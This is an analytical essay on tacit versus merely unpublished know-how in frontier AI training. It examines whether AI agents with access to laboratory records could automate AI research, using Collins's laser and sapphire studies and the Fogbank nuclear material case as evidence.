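# Tacit and merely unpublished knowledge in frontier AI training

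## What counts as tacit, and what is only unpublished

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without putting it into words, often because they cannot. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in crafts, laboratories and firms. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, takes a great deal of know-how. Know-how here means everything a team must know to get a training run right, whether or not anyone has written or said it. Published papers contain only part of it. Whether the rest will keep AI systems from taking over AI research depends on how much of it is tacit and how much the laboratories have written down but not published.

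Suppose the configuration file for a training run sets the learning-rate warm-up to 8,000 steps, while every other run at the laboratory uses 2,000. The warm-up is an opening phase in which the corrections to the model grow from almost nothing to their full size. One engineer remembers why this run's is longer. A colleague who calls her reason "tacit" might mean any of four things. She may have explained it fourteen months ago in a chat thread that nobody outside the company can see and few inside it would think to look for. She may never have written it down, but would explain it in a minute if asked. She may remember a reason that is no longer the real one, if she wanted to cure a spike in the loss (the measure of the model's prediction error) but a later change to the data cured it anyway, and the long warm-up now helps with something nobody has noticed. Or she may have looked at the curves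 of a dozen short runs and picked the one that seemed healthy, without being able to say what made it seem so.

To a newcomer, all four cases look like a number with no explanation. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, describes the general problem that a project relies more on its oral history once the intent behind a design is lost. But a search would recover the engineer's reason in the first case, and a short conversation would recover it in the second, while neither would help much in the other two.

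### Polanyi's claim and Collins's three kinds

Only the engineer's ability to recognise a healthy training curve fits the classical idea of tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observed that a cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and that she may hold an entirely wrong theory of it and ride just as well. He explained that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its particulars without attending to them; a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. Polanyi found the same structure in judgement. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks, but they learn to recognise a disease at the bedside, under a teacher, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects. An engineer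 who can see that a training run is going wrong resembles a doctor making a diagnosis more than a cyclist.

Polanyi accepted that the particulars of tacit knowledge can sometimes be identified. Motion studies can pick out some of the muscular acts in a skill. He also cites experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when questioned. An observer with the data could identify the syllables that the subjects could not. Still, Polanyi considered such analysis incomplete, because a learner who has all the fragments must still find the knack of coordinating them, and he argued that any instruction depends on an intelligent effort by the person following it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique, points out that his famous sentence leaves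 open whether "cannot tell" means at any one moment or ever.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied how physicists learn from one another to build equipment, came to think that "tacit" covered three different things. The first is relational tacit knowledge, which Collins describes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* as tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. For example, a host who forgets to warn a guest that the front door sticks has relational tacit knowledge of the door.

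Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for this: to correct an imbalance of angle α at speed v, steer towards the side of the imbalance in a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by that rule, but Collins thought a robot with faster reactions might, and he concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Collective tacit knowledge is held by a society. Philosophia Scientiæ's *Appel à contributions/ Call for Papers* for an issue on Collins's framework illustrates it with riding a bicycle in traffic, where the right move depends on how other people will interpret it.

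Collins ranked relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge as weak, medium and strong in their resistance to explication. He holds that people could in principle spell out the first two, but that nobody can do so for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", which he says is not a prophecy. Turner (2013) disputes the collective kind in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that a social account of people's capacities for understanding and interpretation explains the same things without it. Scholars also disagree about whether tacit knowledge can be converted into explicit knowledge, a debate that Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) survey in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. They contrast the management theorists Nonaka and Takeuchi, who held that people make this conversion through metaphors, concepts and models, with Tsoukas, who objected that skilled knowing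 has an ineffable side that no conversion captures.

Relational knowledge matters most for AI training because it is so easy to mistake for the deeper kinds. Collins notes that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, because relational knowledge also passes only through contact with the person who has it until somebody spells it out. A team that got a method to work only after visiting its inventors knows that it needed contact, but not whether the inventors could have put the missing piece in an email.

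Much relational knowledge is simply unpublished or unrecorded, and secrets are the clearest case. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, stresses that on Collins's account secrets are tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships, so the engineer's chat thread is tacit for a competitor but explicit for a colleague who finds it. Within an organisation, however, most unshared knowledge stays unshared for reasons nobody chose, such as people being too busy to articulate what they know, according to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge within organisations through AI. The word "tacit" was already being used loosely when Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to it and asked for greater precision.

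### Four kinds of know-how and three ways to get it

For an AI system working in a laboratory, why someone has not shared a piece of knowledge matters less than whether it is in the laboratory's internal records. These include documents, code and its change history, experiment data, run logs, and chat and meeting transcripts. Recorded knowledge is know-how in these records that the laboratory has not published. Sayable but unrecorded knowledge is know-how that someone could state if asked, but that nobody has written down. Unrecognised knowledge is something that affects the result although the people doing the work do not know that it matters. Strictly tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders cannot put into words and that others acquire only by practice or by taking part.

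An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a search function and a computing cluster. It can obtain know-how in three ways without involving whoever holds it. It can read a statement of the know-how, infer it from many examples of practice (learning from traces), or rediscover it through experiment (re-deriving). Re-deriving uses execution feedback, which is the errors, logs and measured results that come back when code runs.

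| Kind of know-how | Example from training | Ways to get it without the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A chat thread explains why the warm-up lasts 8,000 steps | Reading, if a search finds the thread |
| Sayable but unrecorded | An engineer knows that one group of machines slows large jobs, and quietly avoids it | Learning from traces, since her past jobs show the pattern; re-deriving, by timing the machines |
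| Unrecognised | The order in which a script happens to serve the data keeps near-copies of a document apart, and the model trains better for it | Re-deriving, by changing the order and comparing results |
| Strictly tacit | A researcher sees from the shape of a loss curve that a run will fail | Learning from traces, if the records pair enough curves with decisions; re-deriving, by testing which features predict failure |

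It is debatable whether unrecognised knowledge counts as knowledge. Collins's example is of laser builders who copied a short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. The objection is reasonable, but a result can still depend on a detail that no member of the team would mention in an interview, however long. An agent that copies the old script gets the benefit of that detail, and loses it if it removes the detail while tidying the script.

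A note makes sense only to a reader with enough context. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* discusses Duguid's argument that a message carrying its own instructions for use must either be complete in itself or come with a "codebook" that explains it. For example, the commit message (a programmer's short note on a code change) "longer warmup, same fix as the March run" is useless to anyone who cannot find out what happened in March. In a well-kept archive, other records supply part of the codebook, and a model's general knowledge of machine learning supplies more, but only testing can show how much is still missing.

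Learning from traces is different because nobody has to state the knowledge. The game-playing program AlphaGo is an early example. Chuma and colleagues recount how its networks learned to judge positions from expert games and from play against itself, and they note that such systems are now guided by learned weights that come with no stated reasons. The expert games were traces of practice, and the self-play was re-derivation by experiment. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which frontier training lacks, so the example shows only that a machine can acquire know-how that nobody has put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which otherwise focuses on concerns about what AI systems fail to pick up, grants that pretraining, the first and largest phase of a language model's training, captures some tacit knowledge.

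### What a training project leaves behind

How far an agent can get in these three ways depends on what the records contain, which varies with the stage of the work. A project usually starts with planning, when researchers decide how large the model will be and how much data and computing power to use. They often fit curves to a series of small runs to predict a large one. This stage leaves design documents, spreadsheets and margin comments. A design document records the team's choice and, unless it was written in a hurry, explains why the team rejected the alternatives.

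To prepare training data, the team collects text, code and images, removes duplicates and whatever it considers poor, and sets the proportions of the mixture. Nearly all of this happens in code, and version control records every change with its author, date and commit message, often together with the reviewers' discussion. It does not record the time someone spent reading samples, or the sense they developed of which websites were worth keeping.

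Researchers run hundreds or thousands of small experiments before the main run. In an ablation, they change or remove one component and compare the outcome with a baseline. An experiment tracker, a database of runs, stores each run's configuration and measured curves. It includes the failed runs that published papers usually leave out. It rarely records why a run failed, or what the researcher concluded and tried next, though the order of the runs gives a hint.

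The main pretraining run then occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The software writes run logs, which are time-stamped records of the loss, speed, hardware faults and restarts. Engineers take turns watching the run. When the loss jumps, they may go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), skip a stretch of data or lower the learning rate, and they argue about the choice in a chat channel or on a call. Some teams write an incident report afterwards. In post-training, the stage that turns the raw model into a usable assistant or agent, the team trains the model on demonstrations and on rewards for good answers, and tests the result repeatedly. This work leaves reward definitions, instructions for graders, evaluation scores, many sample outputs, and chat messages in which people complain that the new version seems worse but struggle to say how.

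Across all these stages, automatic records of what the team did are fairly complete, because configurations, logs and trackers fill up whether or not anyone has time to write. The team's reasons are recorded only if busy people write them down, and a conversation in a corridor leaves no record. The Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* compares science in general to an iceberg. Just below the waterline are notebooks, logs and technical notes, which outsiders can reach only in part, and deeper down is knowledge that survives only in living memory. Frontier training probably has a larger share of its submerged knowledge in notes and logs than most laboratory sciences do, since researchers do almost all of the work by typing at computers that store what they type.

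### The tacit barrier argument

The claim that unwritten know-how will keep AI systems from automating frontier AI research, here called the tacit barrier, seldom appears as a complete argument, but its parts appear separately. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), which is about social science, states one part most bluntly when it says that AI systems work on codified knowledge and "have no access to the tacit dimension". *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* predicts that deficits in tacit knowledge will stymie frontier tasks. Combined and applied to AI training, the argument is as follows.

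1. Getting a frontier training run right takes know-how that published papers and public code do not contain.
2. The know-how missing from publications is missing from writing altogether, and exists only in the heads, habits and conversations of the people who do the work. (The distinction between tacit and unpublished knowledge attacks this premise.)
3. An AI system can acquire such know-how only from writing that states it.
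4. Rediscovering the know-how by experiment would cost too much time and computing power.
5. Therefore unwritten know-how will keep AI systems from automating frontier AI research.

Premise 1 is hardly in doubt, and it makes premise 2 seem more credible than it should. When a competent group working from a paper fails to reproduce its result, the failure shows that the paper was insufficient but leaves open whether the original group's notebooks contained the missing information.

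Collins himself gives the most careful defence of something like premise 2. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific knowledge takes shape in mostly spoken talk within small closed groups of experts, and that language models cannot or do not currently reach that talk. This is hard to fault as a description of a model trained on public text. But they also count emails and text messages as a continuation of the conversation, once the parties know each other from meeting face to face. So in a laboratory that runs on chat channels, much of the closed group's talk is already text that an agent with the right permissions can search. The face-to-face condition still matters, because people who know each other well leave things out of their messages, which is the codebook problem again. Collins and Thorne also hold that as a science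 matures some of its tacit knowledge gets written down, "but never all of it".

Other objections would hold even against a perfect archive. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on software agents in companies, says research on knowledge management has nearly always assumed a human reader, who can interpret ambiguity and get by with incomplete documentation. According to the paper, agents cannot ask for clarification in conversation, cannot tolerate ambiguous instructions, and can view only a limited amount of text at once. If so, a person might still need to rewrite recorded knowledge before an agent could use it. Whether agents can ask for clarification depends on how a company sets them up, and the other two limits depend on how capable the models are, so all three look less permanent than any limit Polanyi described. Learning from traces separately weakens premise 3, because it requires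 records of practice but no statement of the know-how. Whether premise 4 holds depends on how much time and compute the experiment takes. An agent can time a group of machines in minutes, but finding a detail that matters only at full scale may take a full-scale run.

All of this concerns an AI system inside a laboratory, with access to that laboratory's records. A rival company, a university group or a government that starts from published papers gains nothing if the reason for the 8,000 steps is recorded in another organization's chat archive. It would have to get its own agents to re-derive the reason, hire the engineer or do without. For the insider, the strength of the barrier depends on the bypassed share, which is the part of the needed know-how, weighted by its importance, that an AI system gets from internal records without asking people. The weighting matters because an agent could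 read nine tenths of what a team knows and the run could still fail because it lacked the rest.

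## Physicists who could not work from papers alone

The classic evidence that publications leave out essential know-how comes from physicists who tried to repeat one another's work. Like a rival AI company, most of them worked from the other group's papers and whatever its members chose to tell them.

### The laser that would not lase

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence research laboratory announced the TEA laser (short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"), a carbon dioxide laser that ran at a much higher gas pressure than earlier designs. At high pressure, an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. The laboratory avoided this by sending very short pulses across the gas instead of along it. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

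Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, two of them government establishments and five university departments. He interviewed members of all seven, and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied them with information. About thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing each quarter. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The British learned from the publications that the Canadians had succeeded, but little about how. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article contains enough to prove that you have done the thing, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

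The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a group with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve links that Collins mapped involved someone moving to another laboratory for a period. One visit was often not enough, and builders whose first attempt failed went back or phoned again. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

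Some of what the visitors learned was ordinary secrets. Scientists who felt they were competing would show a visitor round and answer his questions, but they did not volunteer anything he had not asked about. Other gaps were accidental. One laboratory received the equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One sentence would have been enough to tell the first laboratory that it did not need such precision. Collins estimated that co-operation between the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000.

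The best-known detail is the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A* with him, Collins recalls that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the laser's large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode so long that its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful group copied its metal frame, which kept the lead short by holding the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. As Collins and Thorne point out, a builder could follow either practice without understanding inductance, although they think whoever invented the inverted mounting probably understood it. So the copiers had unrecognised knowledge that somebody at the source may have been able to explain. In a similar case in the 1974 study, a scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised from experience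 that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people had thought insignificant.

A circuit diagram leaves out lengths and positions by design. A photograph or an assembly drawing would have included the frame, and anyone copying it faithfully would have made the lead short without knowing why. In AI training, the published method resembles the circuit diagram, while the laboratory's code and configuration files are much of the apparatus. An agent that reruns those files also gets the settings nobody noticed, but not the condition of the machines or the habits of the people watching the run. Even copying the apparatus may not be enough. One British group built what it believed was an exact replica of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

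Collins did not claim that building from print was impossible. He mentions an American university group that was then trying to work from a later article with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. The group's first step was to telephone the authors to check the tolerances. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device. The British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

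### Measuring how long sapphire rings

The quality factor of a material, or Q, indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because such mirrors add less noise, and sapphire looked promising. For about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

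In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes how the Glasgow group finally measured a high Q in sapphire. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom he calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. The group spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions with a crystal Checkhov had left behind, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow laboratory notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and after another week of work they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

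The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times how quickly the ringing dies away. Any energy that leaks away through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low. Checkhov used a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in sympathy with the crystal. He halved the two and a half hours that the Glasgow group had spent pumping out air, since a poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs. He replaced their steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk, which he sometimes greased by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method, found that some people's skin worked better than others', and wrote entries in their notebook about switching from "George-grease back to Fred-grease". They thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They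 used to believe they had found the true value once several runs gave the same result, but Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

Some of this was already in print. In a book published in English in 1985, Braginsky and two colleagues mention that a film of fat, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. They also include a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, though Collins notes that a reader could easily take it as schematic. An agent could miss these details too, since the remark about fat is one sentence in a whole book. It would be more likely to find them in the run records, if those listed the thread, the grease and the resulting Q for every attempt.

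For this study he defined tacit knowledge broadly, as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or did not, put into words or diagrams. He gave five reasons why knowledge might pass only through personal contact. These correspond only roughly to the four kinds of know-how that matter for an agent with access to records.

| Why the knowledge did not pass | Example from the sapphire work | Kind of know-how |
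|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the holder hides a trick, or a journal has no room for it | How good a vacuum a trial run needs | Merely unpublished; recorded if it is in a notebook, otherwise sayable but unrecorded |
| Mismatched salience: each side attends to different variables, so one does not tell and the other does not ask | The short thread | Sayable but unrecorded, or recorded and overlooked |
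| Ostensive: someone has to point at it, demonstrate it or let the learner feel it | How much grease is enough | Strictly tacit |
| Unrecognised: the holder does it without realising that it matters | Features of the thread and clamp whose importance only repeated trials revealed | Unrecognised |
| Uncognised or uncognisable: people do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | None; both groups already shared the language of science | Strictly tacit |

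Collins listed several details under more than one reason. He put the vacuum and the thread length under concealment, mismatched salience or both, and the application of grease under the three reasons that follow concealment. Ostensive knowledge is the hardest to classify. A Glasgow experimenter could see that the band of grease on the crystal was slightly too thin, but could not describe the right amount in words. Engineers recognize a bad loss curve in a similar way, but the experiment tracker stores the curve with the outcome of the run, whereas nobody recorded the thickness of the grease.

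Collins proposed that scientists should report how hard a result had been to get. He wrote a specimen statement with invented figures of 17 months and about 165 runs before the first success, then around seven runs for each new sample. He thought that scientists avoid such admissions because they look like weakness. An experiment tracker stores most of these numbers whether or not researchers choose to report them.

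The Glasgow group never worked from the Moscow notebooks, so the study compares publications with visits and doesn't show how much the internal records could have helped. In the only episode involving the notebooks, they were more reliable than the memory of the most skilled person involved. Contact also gave the Glasgow physicists confidence in the Russian results, which kept them going through months of failure. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the results independently, using tungsten wire. Re-deriving the technique was therefore possible, but it had taken the West most of twenty years.

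### Eight reasons for ignoring a paper

The laser and sapphire studies are about making apparatus work, while Collins and Thorne examine how scientists judge what to take seriously. Their main example is a survey that Collins describes in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*. Late in 2010 a university physicist sent him a published paper arguing that the existing gravitational-wave detectors could never work, because the light inside them travels through a vacuum. Collins emailed it to twelve specialists and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further. Eight had never heard of the journal and nine had never heard of the author. Only one said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds.

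Collins listed eight components of the specialists' judgement, based on the replies and his own knowledge of the field. The right-hand column below gives an assessment of whether a system could supply each one if it could read the public literature and the group's own mail, chat and meeting transcripts.

| Component | Could the records supply it? |
|---|---|
| Training and membership direct attention to some work and away from other work | Largely, from what members cite, circulate and discuss |
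| Tacit aspects of style | Partly, by learning from papers that the group accepted or dismissed |
| Never heard of the journal | Yes, by searching for mentions of it |
| Never heard of the author | Yes, in the same way |
| Never came across this article or similar ones by the author | Yes, in the same way |
| The author has little record of accomplishment | Mostly; publication databases give the record, and discussions of hiring or refereeing suggest the standard |
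| The journal and paper are incestuous in their authors and citations | Yes for the counts, less clearly for how much is too much |
| A typical anti-relativity paper, of a kind that is past its sell-by date | Yes, from the literature and from earlier dismissals |

Collins would dispute several of these answers. He tested the eight components on himself and could use only the last. He had not heard of the journal either, but he did not know which journals a physicist ought to have heard of, so he could infer nothing from that. The objection is fair for a human visitor, but a system with ten years of the group's mail could work out how soon members normally mention any serious paper about their detectors. If they usually do so within weeks, their silence about this author's many earlier papers is informative.

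But a brilliant paper by an unknown author also starts with no mentions. Collins and Thorne therefore argue that statistical criteria would rule out innovation, and that physicists would not accept them in place of their own sense of relevance. The physicists' criteria carry a similar risk, since unfamiliarity also counts against a paper under several of them. Two respondents acknowledged that they might be overlooking someone with a great insight. Collins and Thorne say that some wild ideas survive because the community respects the person who proposes them. An agent would need to recognise that respect as well.

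They call the criteria "almost entirely tacit". Yet respondents reported seven of the eight in writing once somebody asked, so much of this knowledge can be stated but had not been recorded. Chuma and colleagues call this kind of tacit knowledge "contingent", because a new question can bring it out. The thresholds are harder to state. Collins admits, for example, that his article about the episode cites his own work about as heavily as the rejected paper cites its author's. The stated reasons may also be wrong or incomplete, as they were in Polanyi's example of the electric shocks.

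### "Cannot" and "do not currently"

Collins and Thorne make two different claims when they write that language models "cannot or do not currently access" expert talk. Models do not currently have access because they have learned from public text and have not been given records of experts' meetings. A laboratory can change that by transcribing its meetings and letting an agent read them. The emails and texts that Collins and Thorne count as conversation do not need transcribing.

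They expect models to be able to take in spoken discussion soon. They worry that models would then learn from everybody's talk, whereas science depends on small groups that control who contributes. This is a good reason not to feed a model every conversation on the internet. It is a weaker objection to using a laboratory's private archive, since only members and their invited colleagues contributed to it.

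To claim that some knowledge cannot be written down, one must also argue that even a complete transcript would leave something out. Collins and Thorne say that learning from talk requires structured exposure, which begins with an apprenticeship in physics as a whole and only then moves to a specialty. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists without that apprenticeship, and they think a model placed in the same community would lack it too. A model that learns from the general literature before it reads a laboratory's mail does follow roughly this order, but it learns only from text, and they hold that socialisation depends heavily on speech. Experiments would be needed to find out whether text is enough.

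Collins and Thorne's experiment does not settle the question. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning a car. Their version is set after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025 all 20 models they tried advised switching, and none considered that the prizes might have changed in value. All ten people whose answers they analysed did consider it, though Collins and Thorne had left out four other replies. None of the models had access to a group's internal talk, so the result does not show whether models cannot do this or currently do not. The experiment also tested only models from early 2025, and Collins and Thorne expected later ones to handle the puzzle once people had written about it.

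Collins himself is better evidence that talk can convey the substance of expertise. He could not do the calculations or help build a detector, but he had discussed the physics with specialists for years. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which Collins and a physicist each answered seven technical questions. Nine other physicists then tried to identify him. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist. In a second test, in 2015, four specialists marked anonymous answers to eight new questions. Out of 32 points, three gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27, Collins scored 25, and three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19.

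If someone can learn this much through language without doing the work, a record of the language ought to contain much of what he learned. One of his mistakes supports this. Asked why a detector might go underground, he gave an explanation based on wind and air density that had been right ten years earlier. Physicists had since concluded that ripples in the ground mattered more, and he could have learned this from a 2011 review article. However, he had learned by taking part, so he could ask questions and notice when an answer puzzled people, which a reader of transcripts cannot do.

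The same chapter has the best evidence for the other side. In September 2015, when the first gravitational-wave signal arrived, Collins was receiving the physicists' email. The 104 messages he kept from the first two days came from 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, where a few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He could read everything they wrote but often could not tell how seriously to take it. When he remarked that one argument was very weird, a physicist agreed, then added that it was perhaps less weird considering whom it came from. Collins did not know that person, so he could not use the hint. He calls the ability he lacked domain-specific discrimination and says it takes years to acquire, whereas a few emails or calls could fill the gaps in his technical knowledge.

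Collins's second example dates from 1996, when Joseph Weber published a paper that looked respectable, although his earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost credibility. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. In 2015 the same paper passed the automated screening of arXiv, the server on which physicists post papers before peer review. The screening program did not have the physicists' mail, though, so its failure to flag the paper shows only that a paper's text does not reveal its author's standing.

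Two days of email are also a small sample. An agent could read everything a colleague had written over ten years, together with other people's written reactions, such as the remark about the weird argument. The record would still be skewed, because people rarely express a low opinion of a colleague in a channel that the colleague reads. Collins heard one of the franker assessments in an interview. It concerned a self-confident physicist whom others respected too much to brush aside.

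Taking part in discussions also trains judgement, because participants are corrected. Someone who raises a naive objection in a meeting learns from the response at once that it was naive, while someone reading the transcript sees only the corrections other people received. An agent in an AI laboratory can partly make up for this by learning from results. If one engineer repeatedly warns that a run is unstable and another repeatedly says it will recover, the agent can eventually check the logs to see who was right and learn whose warnings to heed. It can't do this for ideas that a senior researcher talked the team out of trying, because they were never tested.

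## Fogbank: an organisation that had its own records and still could not repeat the process

The Glasgow physicists had visits from a Moscow expert but not the Moscow notebooks. An organisation that must repeat its own process after its experts have left has only its records, which makes its position closer to that of an agent searching a laboratory's archive. The United States government was in this position in 2000, when it needed more Fogbank, a material it had stopped making about ten years earlier.

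Fogbank is the code name for a material used in some American nuclear warheads. Its composition, use and manufacture are classified. Outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas, which sits between the two stages of a thermonuclear weapon and helps the first set off the second. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, a plant at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989, when it finished the last W76 warheads for the Navy's submarine missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed a new supply of Fogbank.

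### What NNSA had, and what it had lost

*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the fullest public account of the restart. NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the production experts had retired or left. The production facilities were gone too, apart from a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests.

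NNSA disputed part of this. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied losing the recipe or forgetting how to produce the material, but conceded that losing experienced people had made it harder to build a new production line. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "recipe" means written instructions. NNSA had enough records to work out a process, but in March 2007 it still could not make usable Fogbank.

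NNSA listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks in 2000 and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Until then, staff were to practise in the pilot plant. They did so from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons. After funding returned in 2004, they learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less work in the pilot plant than NNSA had planned.

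The new plant opened about a year late. Its construction schedule had no slack, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and production plants, but the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was not finished until September 2008.

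GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, NNSA spent $22 million on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited. (The Washington Examiner's essay adds the $23 million to the $69 million, which already includes it.) NNSA's 2009 estimate for the whole W76 programme was about $3.1 billion, so the $22 million spent on fixing production was less than 1 per cent of that.

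GAO blamed the year's delay on poor risk management and noted that the plant's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly, so missing knowledge should not be blamed for all of it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that NNSA had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, roughly two years after the plant opened. The agency had originally allowed about that long for relearning. Those two years of work in a full-size plant, on top of the earlier pilot work, are therefore a better measure of the effect of the missing know-how than the one-year delay.

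NNSA might have avoided some of the trouble by developing the substitute earlier. It considered one in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. Yet in its own report on lessons from an earlier warhead, it had cautioned staff against reasoning that "we did it before so we can do it again". GAO concluded that NNSA used such guidance selectively. Some of the trouble therefore came from not following advice in its own records.

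### Why no record could have contained the answer

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the W76's nuclear components, explained the failed batches in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises it. Most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed it from historical records. The team also needed a new building that met modern health and safety requirements. The batches failed because the new Fogbank was purer than the old, and the material needed a certain impurity to work as intended.

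The failure came about as follows.

1. The feed material that went into the original process contained a small amount of the impurity, and the cleaning methods of the time left some of it behind.
2. What remained slightly altered the structure of the Fogbank.
3. A later stage of production depended on that altered structure, although nobody had documented, tested or controlled the dependence.
4. The original workers could therefore make good Fogbank without knowing that the impurity mattered.
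5. The new plant used modern cleaning methods, which removed more of the impurity. The structure changed, and the quality of the product fell.

Nobody knew that Fogbank was worse without this impurity, so nobody could have written an instruction to leave some in. Better record-keeping in the 1980s would therefore not have helped, and neither would interviewing every retired worker. A longer manual might even have misled the new team, because people who purify a material normally treat an impurity as something to reduce. If the old specification mentioned this one at all, it would naturally have set an upper limit.

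GAO's explanation, that NNSA lost its knowledge because it kept few records and its experts left, cannot be right about the impurity, because NNSA never knew what the impurity did. The explanation may well be right about other parts of the process. NNSA also lost a plant whose imperfect cleaning had supplied the impurity without anyone paying attention to it. Similarly, copying the frame of a TEA laser kept the electrical lead short for builders who had never thought about its length.

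The first lesson for AI training is that even complete records can omit what nobody realised mattered. This is almost a truism, and Fogbank doesn't show how often such omissions matter, because it is famous for being such a striking case. The lesson also applies only to explicit statements, since records can contain measurements whose importance nobody recognised. If a chemist in 1985 had routinely noted the composition of each batch, the decisive number would have been in the files. An agent that looked only for explanations would miss it, but comparing measurements from good and bad batches might reveal it.

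### How the team found it

The new team had more than documents to work with. *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016), an editorial for software developers, describes the job as reverse engineering from the surviving documents, facilities and material. The team could probably get old Fogbank easily. Dennis Ruddy, who ran Y-12 for its contractor, said that a facility there reprocessed a classified material from old weapons for use in refurbished ones, and The War Zone takes this to be part of the Fogbank work.

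The records described the old process and included failures similar to those in the new plant, but not their cause. By comparing the records with the new production runs, investigators traced the poor quality to a change in the material's structure, and from there to the missing impurity. This took months, according to Desmond. The team then worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount. The requirement was now on record for the next team to read.

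The records let the team narrow the search from hundreds of conditions to those that differed from the old process, but the team still needed experiments to identify which difference mattered.

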